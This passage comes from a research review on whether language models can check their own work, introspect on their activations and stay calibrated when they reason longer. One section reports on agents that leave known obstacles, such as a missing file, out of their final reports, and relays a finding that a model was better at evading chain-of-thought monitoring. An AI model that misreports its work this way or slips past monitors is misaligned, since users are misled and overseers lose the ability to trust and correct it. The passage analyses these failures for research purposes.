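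A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct score of 0, even if it justified the score with an invented error. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs no less accurately.

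The prover then learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the prover gives itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's score for the assessment, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m,$$

provided that the output has the required format. With a well-argued assessment ($m=1$), the extreme cases are:

| Proof | Prover's own verdict | Reward |
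|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Correct | 0 |

The prover gets more reward for admitting a failure than for denying it, but much less than for giving a correct proof. So it has no incentive to fail on purpose, and it gets the most reward by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

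As the prover improves, its mistakes become subtler and the verifier starts to miss them. The verifier then needs new examples, which take experts longer and longer to grade. DeepSeek automated the grading by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm any faults it reported. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses gave it, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds of training, this replaced human grading entirely.

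Repeated checking is effective if the checks fail independently. A verifier that detects a flaw only 20% of the time would miss it in all 64 of 64 independent checks less than once in a million cases. But if the verifier doesn't understand why a step is invalid, all 64 checks may pass it. Output consistency has the same weakness as a measure of confidence.

The finished model does both jobs. For the hardest problems it wrote 64 proofs and checked each 64 times, which makes 4,096 checks before any revision. It then revised the best proofs using the faults it had found, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results:

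| Contest | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 of 120 points on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. More important for self-correction, its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it had typically identified the real faults. Its judgement therefore largely agreed with the experts', though on only 24 problems.

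In a separate experiment on 31 problems from the Olympiad's 2024 shortlist, the model could revise each proof up to seven times. Average scores rose substantially with more revision, and the proofs that the model rated highest scored well above its average. DeepSeek's verifier graded the proofs, so a proof with a flaw that both the prover and the verifier missed would have counted as correct. The contest results don't have this problem, but they reflect both better training and thousands of checks per question, which most users won't pay for.

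### Obstacles missing from an agent's report

An AI agent often ends its work with a report to the user, who may never look at the work itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the November 2026 announcement of two new models, describes two tests in which the new models failed to report obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

Suppose an agent has to compare two years of sales but can't find the file for one year. It estimates the missing figures and reports that the comparison is complete. It may have failed at monitoring, by treating the estimate as a normal step or by losing track of the missing file during a long task. Or it may have registered the problem and not mentioned it, which is a failure of reporting. The user gets the same misleading report either way, but better error detection would help only with the monitoring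 failure.

OpenAI's descriptions suggest that the problem lies in how the models report their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' safety documentation, relays OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes a page titled "Blocker Deception". However, an obstacle may be "known" only in the sense that an error message appeared in the agent's text, which doesn't show that the agent still took account of it when writing the report. Even a deliberate omission could come from a habit of writing short, positive summaries rather than an aim to deceive.

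OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the agent can probably detect obstacles. It may still have failed to notice them without the instructions, because telling it to report obstacles may also prompt it to go back and look for them. Asking the agent afterwards whether anything went wrong may prompt the same search.

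The chain of thought can provide better evidence. If the agent wrote "the file is missing, so I will estimate" and then reported a complete comparison, it probably noticed the problem but failed to report it. If the chain of thought never mentions the file, the cause remains uncertain, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its chain of thought in some tests. Researchers can't conclude that such a model missed an obstacle just because its chain of thought doesn't mention it.

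## Can a model observe its own internal states?

In philosophy, introspection is the ability to observe one's own mental states. A model learns what is in its chain of thought by reading the text, as an outsider would. Users can't see the activations behind the text, and the model has no written record of them. If it could still report on them accurately, people could ask whether an answer came from firm knowledge or a guess and have some reason to trust the reply.

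### Privileged access and second-order computation

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) names two conditions that a test must meet to establish introspection. One is privileged access, which means the report must depend on something the input alone doesn't reveal. A woman who names the tune running through her head is reporting something only she could know. If she says before a job interview that she is nervous, she tells onlookers nothing they couldn't have guessed. Similarly, when a model calls an obscure tax question "hard for me", anyone could have guessed that from the question.

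The other condition is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation of another internal state and not merely from using that state. A model that labels a film review as negative uses activations that readers of the review can't see, but the label is about the film. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be reliable and would depend on hidden information, but the rule wouldn't represent the activations, just as the metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature without representing it. Accurate reports alone therefore can't show that a model meets this condition.

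In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) use a less demanding definition of introspection that plays down privileged access. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise mostly define introspection by what a model can do, so the dispute is partly about what the word means and partly about what the experiments show.

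### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would behave in hypothetical situations, for example whether its answer would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it had information the records did not contain.

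The model may have got that information by simulating its answer. A person who is asked for the last letter of the word they would use for a sofa can think of the word and read off the letter. This requires privileged access, because one person might say "sofa" and another "couch", but it doesn't require observing how the word came to mind. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's group also recognised this possibility.

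The advantage also does not extend to every task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a later experiment by Song and colleagues in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own token probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Predicting labels made from activations

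Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried to test access to activations directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her or hate her. For each description, they measured the model's activations along a chosen direction and turned the result into one of two labels. They then showed the model a list of descriptions with their labels and asked it to label a new one. The model did better than chance, and they concluded that it could monitor its activations.

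One of the directions Singh and colleagues used came from a probe trained to tell ethical from unethical actions, so a model could predict most of the labels correctly by judging the actions. They removed this shortcut by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe. The new direction had no particular meaning, but the labels the model had to predict still came from its activations, so a model that could observe its activations should still have been able to predict them. Instead, accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

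Other labels came from the directions along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the numbers that represent the words before the model's layers process them. The classifier matched or beat the model, although it had no access to the later activations that defined the labels.

A few hundred examples may be too few to identify an arbitrary direction among thousands of activations. Singh and colleagues tested this possibility with a Qwen model that can read much longer prompts, and accuracy was low again. Their results show that the original experiment didn't require introspection, though a better version might.

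The same problem appeared in an experiment on conflicting beliefs. Researchers gave a model a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and asked it to predict how strongly its activations favoured "Paris" or "Rome". Choosing from three possible labels, Llama 3 70B correctly predicted the label for the true answer 46% of the time. A classifier that saw only the input representations of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time.

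### Injecting a concept

An experimenter can guarantee that the input doesn't reveal the answer by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with nine of Anthropic's Claude models. To represent a concept such as bread, a researcher records the activations while a model reads about bread and subtracts the activations for neutral text. The difference is a list of numbers, $v$, which the researcher adds to the model's activations $h$ at one layer:

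$$h' = h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Lindsey told the models that he might inject a "thought" in this way, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the experiment, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. They almost never reported an injection when there was none. In one example, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It had not yet written any output from which it could have inferred the injection.

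Asking a model whether a pattern was injected into its activations is a better test than asking what it is thinking about. Adding the pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model might complete "I am thinking about" with "bread" without registering anything about its own state. But the pattern has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey argues that answering "yes" takes a further step, in which the model recognises something unusual in its activations. He treats this as indirect evidence and says the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialised.

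In another experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injection to Claude. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that Claude's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as on whether the word fit the conversation.

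### Do injections simply make a model say "yes"?

Injecting a concept might disturb a model so that it answers "yes" to all sorts of questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. With injections at certain layers, Qwen reported that another model had received an injection about as often as it reported one in itself, so its reports at those layers are poor evidence of introspection. At other layers, it reported injections in itself more often than in the other model, but some bias remained. At one setting, it answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections more often than either of these at the same setting.

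In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten words in a prompt and asked the model which word was affected, rather than whether an injection had happened. Gemma 3 12B chose the right word 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy was below chance when the injections were equally strong but in random directions, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result.

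A model may still need very little self-knowledge to locate a change injected into its activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and trained a probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

| OLMo 3 32B | Probe | Model's own answer |
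|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | not reported |
| Early in pre-training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| After pre-training | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe did better than chance even on a network with random weights, so an injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network without any learning. The model later learns to report the trace, but this doesn't mean it can report on its other computations. Its success at reporting the trace fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected at the seventh layer instead of the first.

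### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a report as correct only if the model named the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts. Qwen detected 54% of injections at its best layer but named no more than 14% correctly at any layer. Its wrong answers were mostly common, concrete and pleasant words, and 75% of them were "apple". If the model could partly identify the injected concept, its wrong answers should instead be related to that concept, such as "river" for "ocean".

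Stopping the injection before the model began its answer hardly changed how often the model detected it, but made the model much less likely to mention the right concept, especially for injections at later layers. Correct concept names also appeared later in the answer than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model first detects a disturbance and then guesses its content, and that continuing the injection pushes the model towards the right word.

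In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that some information about an injected concept survives after the injection is removed. They injected a concept into the first part of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, removed it, and then asked the model about it. When the model had to choose from a list of nine concepts, its activations near the last layer picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit.

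### A default "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects injections. They found internal features, called gates, that are active by default and push the model towards answering "no". Hundreds of thousands of other features, called evidence carriers, each respond to certain kinds of disturbance. An injection activates some of these carriers, which together suppress the gates and let the model answer "yes".

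To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts while resetting the most important gates to their normal levels. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' levels from a run with an injection into a run without one, and the model then reported injections up to 25% of the time. These results show that the gates help cause the reports.

This ability appeared during post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish the model at every stage of training, false reports dropped to almost zero after preference training. This kind of training makes the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. Training on example answers alone did not have this effect. Rubin and colleagues' model could locate injections without post-training, so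 the ability to locate an injection may develop separately from the ability to tell whether there was one.

Post-training also seems to teach models to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern behind Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection. Adding a document that explained how a model might introspect raised this to 39.9%, while the probability of a false "yes" rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. Even meaningless filler text improved Qwen's accuracy when the question was vague. Because scores depend so much on the prompt, it is hard to say how well any model introspects in general.

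*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could tell real interventions from sham ones. Their overall AUROC was 0.5007, no better than chance. Probes could detect the interventions in the same activations, so the activations contained information that the models' answers did not reflect. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found similarly that an injected "pain" state changed models' behaviour, but that they didn't report it more often than matched controls, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. Larger models or other prompts might have given different results.

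### Training a model to notice

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to detect concepts injected into their internal states. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5% on concepts it hadn't seen in training. It named 71.2% of the concepts and never reported an injection when there was none. A model can evidently learn to report this kind of internal signal.

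The model may learn only a narrow skill. Rivera and Africa tested a trained Gemma model on patterns that represented the same concepts but were calculated in other ways. Detection stayed high for patterns pointing in nearly the same direction as those used in training, but it fell to between 1% and 9% for three methods whose patterns pointed elsewhere. The model had learned to recognise a type of pattern rather than to notice interference in general.

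Noticing an injection didn't help the models resist it either. When Rivera and Africa injected patterns that favoured a wrong answer to a factual question, the trained Qwen model gave that answer 34.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% before training. Part of the difference arose because strong injections often made the original model produce gibberish, while the trained one stayed fluent.

### Odd prompts mistaken for injections

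In Lindsey's design, every injection also puts the model in an unusual state. A model that detects only that something is odd would give the same answers as one that detects interference with its activations. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition that makes the prompt strange without changing the activations. The prompt begins with lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a topic, such as gardening, and must bring it up in every reply.

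When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in 11% of the trials with a real one and in 49% of those with an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues then gave models a third option, manipulation of the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What happened | "Injection" | "Odd prompt" | "Nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|
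| Injection | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Odd prompt | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Nothing | 12% | 22% | 66% |

The model could barely tell what kind of disturbance an injection was, and it usually missed the odd prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. That seems right, although the model didn't fail completely, since it answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an odd prompt. Llama did best with injections at a very early layer, close to where the words enter, which may have made injections and odd prompts harder to distinguish. Lindsey's models did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through the network.

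Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. They count a model's report of an internal change as introspective if it depends on the change, this dependence doesn't run through the model's own output, and the report is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Similarly, a person who senses that something is wrong with her memory has learned about her own mind even if she can't tell whether the cause is tiredness or a drug. Singh and colleagues agree that a system that genuinely monitors its internal states might be unable to identify the source of a disturbance. A model could therefore fail their test and still be introspecting, and passing it wouldn't prove second-order computation.

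### Can models explain how they reached an answer?

When users ask a model why it gave an answer, its account can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

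Claude's training text is full of explanations of carrying, but probably contains no description of the method Claude developed. Its explanation is what one would expect from a model that knows how people add but can't observe its own computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites classic experiments from the 1970s in which people similarly gave confident reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

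Models do better at reporting what matters to them in a decision. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom was buying something such as a condo or a holiday. Every option had five attributes, and the person preferred the option with the higher value of

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_5x_5,$$

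where $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the attributes and $w_1$ to $w_5$ are the weights, random numbers between −100 and 100. The models saw example choices but never the weights. Afterwards, in a separate conversation, the researchers asked how heavily the models weighed each attribute.

According to Singh and colleagues, the weights the two models reported correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. They call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense, and models without the training reported unrelated weights. Practice at accurate reporting raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on new kinds of choice. It also improved reports about preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, so the models had learned more than a list of answers.

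Newer models may not need such training. In *Worth the Weight*, Cash and Oppenheimer had models and 436 people choose between homes with six attributes and then state how much each attribute had mattered. GPT-4o was less accurate than people, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate. This is weaker evidence of privileged access than the experiment with random weights, because a model could guess that price matters more than door colour without observing its own states.

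These results can be reconciled with the addition example. The weight a model gives to an attribute is a lasting tendency, and training could store a fact about it ("I care a lot about floor area") along with the tendency. Plunkett's group acknowledges that its models may have retrieved such facts instead of observing a decision as it happened. A person can likewise know that he is stingy without noticing his thoughts when the bill arrives. To report how it did one particular sum, a model needs information about that computation, which no stored fact about the model would supply.

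### Separating self-monitoring from an alarm

The injection experiments have shown that some models' reports can depend on activations that nobody could infer from the text. Singh and colleagues accept this, and their controls show only that a report can depend on an activation without representing it as the model's own. A simple detector of unusual states would explain most of the findings.

To tell the two apart, they propose testing cases where the suspected cue and the thing it supposedly represents don't occur together. For injections, this could mean adding a concept that already fits the text:

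| Trial | Alarm for unusual states | Monitor of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe, no injection | silent | silent |
| Bizarre prompt, no injection | reports | silent |
| "Bread" injected into a poem about stars | reports | reports |
| "Bread" injected into a bread recipe | silent | reports |

The gaslight condition covers the second row, and the fourth row is just as informative. A model could still pass by recognising the signature of injected patterns, as Rivera and Africa's trained models did. The test should therefore use several kinds of interference and models without such training.

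Singh and colleagues also want evidence that a model uses the signal as information about its own processing. To test this, researchers could disturb the activations so that only some answers to ordinary questions become wrong, then check whether the model lowers its confidence in only those answers. There is a hint of such an effect in Ferrara's experiment, where one small Qwen model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial but was less confident in it after a real intervention, with an AUROC of 0.65.

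Finally, if a monitoring mechanism is separate from what it monitors, switching it off should leave what it monitors intact. Macar and colleagues came close to this test. Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of Gemma's reports of an injection, but when the researchers made it name a concept anyway, it was still right 46% of the time, down from 58%. The gates therefore affect the report much more than the information behind it. The experiment did not test whether they do anything similar when a model makes an ordinary mistake without an injection.

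## Does thinking longer make a model a better judge of itself?

After reasoning, a model can judge its answer by reading the reasoning that led to it, including any false starts, checks and rejected alternatives. So longer thinking could improve its judgement of itself even if its introspection is weak.

Longer reasoning usually improves a model's answers, up to a point. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cites several studies in which shorter chains of thought were better, and notes that repeatedly adding "Wait" can make performance rise and fall. But better answers don't guarantee better calibration. If extra thinking raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75% and its confidence from 70% to 95%, its overconfidence doubles from 10 percentage points to 20.

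### Reasoning models with better calibration

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models. Each model solved a question, assessed its confidence, and picked one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models did better on all three measures (ECE, Brier score and AUROC) in 33 of 36 comparisons. Six of the comparisons are doubtful because the tables show identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error.

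Greater accuracy doesn't explain the result. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and the ordinary GLM-4 got 64%. GLM-Z1 still had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the models at regular points in their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' calibration mostly improved steadily as they went on, while the other models showed no consistent improvement. To find out which part of the reasoning helped, the researchers edited the chains of thought of one reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen, and had it judge its confidence from what remained. These are the results on trivia questions:

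| Chain of thought | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking left a one-sided case for the final answer. Accuracy hardly changed, but ECE nearly quadrupled and ended up slightly worse than with no reasoning. The benefit therefore came mostly from considering other answers, and much less from thinking explicitly about confidence. Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, and it reported almost no confidence levels other than 95% and 65%. Its AUROC still rose, because it was mostly right at 95% and mostly wrong at 65%.

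Ordinary models gained much of the same benefit from a prompt with three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on the trivia questions fell from 0.150 to 0.029. This suggests that the reasoning text itself helps, regardless of how the model was trained. But forcing the reasoning models to continue with "Wait" brought no clear further gain.

### Experiments that found harm

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They took 300 statements from reports by the UN's climate panel, whose scientists label their findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess them, limiting how many tokens it could use for thinking. As the limit rose from zero to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to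 21%. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little thinking, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

The model guessed how sure the scientists were but never gave its confidence in those guesses, so the experiment didn't measure calibration in the usual sense. The model could have rated every statement too highly and still, if asked, reported low confidence in its ratings. The experiment does show that extra reasoning can bias a model's judgement of how strong the evidence for a claim is. With web search, the model got 88.3% of the labels right, though it may simply have found the published reports that contain them.

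According to Liu and colleagues, a study by Sha and colleagues found that long chains of thought improved models' performance but made it harder for them to assess themselves accurately. It also found that training small models on the reasoning of large ones made the small models worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The second finding can't be true of every such model. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained this way, and Yoon and colleagues found that it was better calibrated than the ordinary Qwen2.5 and had a higher AUROC.

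### The commitment argument

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a reason why longer thinking could make a model overconfident. They assume that the first few words of the reasoning commit the model to a guess. It generates every later word from a text that already contains this guess, so words that agree with it become more likely. The text looks more and more coherent, and the model takes coherence as a sign that it is right. But the guess was right or wrong from the start. If a share $\varepsilon$ of first guesses is wrong, accuracy stays at $1-\varepsilon$ however long the model thinks, and its overconfidence after $B$ tokens of reasoning is

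$$\text{gap}(B)=c(B)-(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $c(B)$ is its average confidence. In the example at the start of this section, accuracy would stay at 60% while confidence rose to 95%, so the gap would grow to 35 points.

Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, with prompts that asked for different amounts of reasoning. The average confidence in this table is the sum of the accuracy and the gap they report:

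| Reasoning | Right | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 |

These figures contradict the argument's main assumption, that the first guess settles the answer. Accuracy rose by 28 points between no reasoning and the most reasoning. Confidence was already near the maximum and rose by only three points, so the gap between the two halved.

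The paper's case for harm rests instead on its ECE values, which are 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with two or three sentences, and 0.015 with the most reasoning. These values can't be right, because by the paper's own formula ECE is never smaller than the overall difference between confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.245 throughout. The sample is also weak, because only 42% of the replies were usable and an unsure model may be more likely to give an unusable one. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge this risk, and also that real models can revise a first guess.

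### How early do models commit to an answer?

Some evidence suggests that the start of a model's reasoning strongly affects its final answer. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first step leads to a wrong answer, its final answer is likely to be wrong too. But a hard question could cause both errors, even if the model reconsidered its reasoning in between.

Stronger evidence comes from Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), who studied decisions about whether to call a software tool in *Therefore I am. I Think*. In some cases, a probe could read the decision from the activations before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model often justified the new decision in its chain of thought. These results may not apply to mathematics problems, because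 a model can decide whether to use a tool without working anything out.

When a problem needs reasoning, models usually reach the answer later. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted a model after each reasoning step and asked for its answer. Of the problems that the model eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% correctly after the first step. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looked at wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. In 33.8% of its errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning. In the rest, it settled later, so the right answer was still possible at the midpoint.

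Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the answer after every step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically made temporary guesses, then switched to a stable, high-confidence answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change its probability. Cutting the reasoning off at the switch shortened it by up to 55% with hardly any loss of performance.

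Hiremath and Hiremath therefore seem to be right that models commit to an answer, but they usually do so after some exploration. Confidence jumps when the model commits, rather than climbing with each later sentence. A model that commits to a wrong answer can still be confidently wrong, but reasoning longer after that point does little extra damage.

### When the reasoning gives the answer away

The studies conflict partly because they measure confidence differently. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B questions about images, with and without a chain of thought. They compared several measures of confidence, including the probability the model gave to the tokens of its final answer and the agreement among ten attempts (output consistency).

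They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio. This is how much discarding the least confident answers first improves on discarding answers at random, as a fraction of the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. A ratio of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Like AUROC, the ratio measures ranking, not calibration.

| Questions | Answer probability: no reasoning | Answer probability: reasoning | Agreement: no reasoning | Agreement: reasoning |
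|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.525 | 0.264 |
| General knowledge | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| Expert subjects | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| Mathematics | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.345 | 0.684 |

Reasoning made the answer probability a worse guide to correctness on every dataset, but it made agreement a better guide on all of them except pet breeds. Welch and colleagues included that dataset because it tests recognition, which reasoning does little to improve.

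Suppose a model looks at a picture of a two-inch object and concludes, after reasoning, that it is three inches long. Once its text contains "so the length is 3 inches", "3" is the obvious next token in the answer, whatever the picture shows. The probability now reflects how well the answer matches the reasoning rather than how likely it is to be true. To test this explanation, Welch and colleagues blanked out every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the probabilities. On general-knowledge questions, the rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

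The evidence supports this version of the commitment argument: the conclusion reached in the reasoning text raises the model's confidence, as measured by the answer's token probabilities, without making the answer more correct. Length alone doesn't seem to inflate these probabilities, since longer chains of thought went with lower confidence. But harder questions also get longer chains, so this comparison can't show what would happen if the model thought longer about the same question.

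Agreement avoids the problem because every attempt starts its reasoning afresh, and a mistaken conclusion in one can't influence the others.

The choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict, because Yoon and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, and so did Hiremath and Hiremath. Welch and colleagues also tried a version of P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. Reasoning improved its rejection ratio from 0.473 to 0.557 in mathematics, but lowered it from 0.709 to 0.314 on pet breeds.

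### One base model, three kinds of training

Training affects when a model's confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B in three ways on the same collection of mathematics problems:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger reasoning model.
- In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.
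- In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token.

Li and colleagues measured confidence from how strongly the model preferred one continuation over others. At each token, this is

$$c=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i,$$

where $p_1$ to $p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest next tokens. With two candidates at 99% and 1%, $c$ is 2.3. With both at 50%, it is 0.69. Like semantic entropy, such numbers can only rank problems or attempts.

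The study tested this confidence at three stages, on four sets of problems. Before the reasoning, it asked whether confidence was higher on problems that the model would go on to solve by majority vote. During the reasoning, software abandoned attempts whose confidence fell too low. After the reasoning, the software held a vote among only the most confident tenth of the attempts. The table gives averages for the first and last stages:

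| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Right, vote among all attempts | Right, vote among most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

An AUROC of 0.32 is worse than guessing, because the model trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident before problems that it would fail. Reversing its ranking would give an AUROC of 0.68, so its confidence still contained information about whether it would succeed. At this stage, $c$ depends only on the model's confidence in the first token of its reply, which may have little to do with any judgement of difficulty.

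Once the reasoning was complete, the same model's confidence was the most useful of the three. Filtering by confidence raised its accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered the other two models' accuracy. About half of the gain came from AIME 2025, an American competition with only 30 problems. During the reasoning, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning benefited most clearly on the competition problems. On AIME 2024, abandoning weak attempts raised its accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% with 30% of the tokens.

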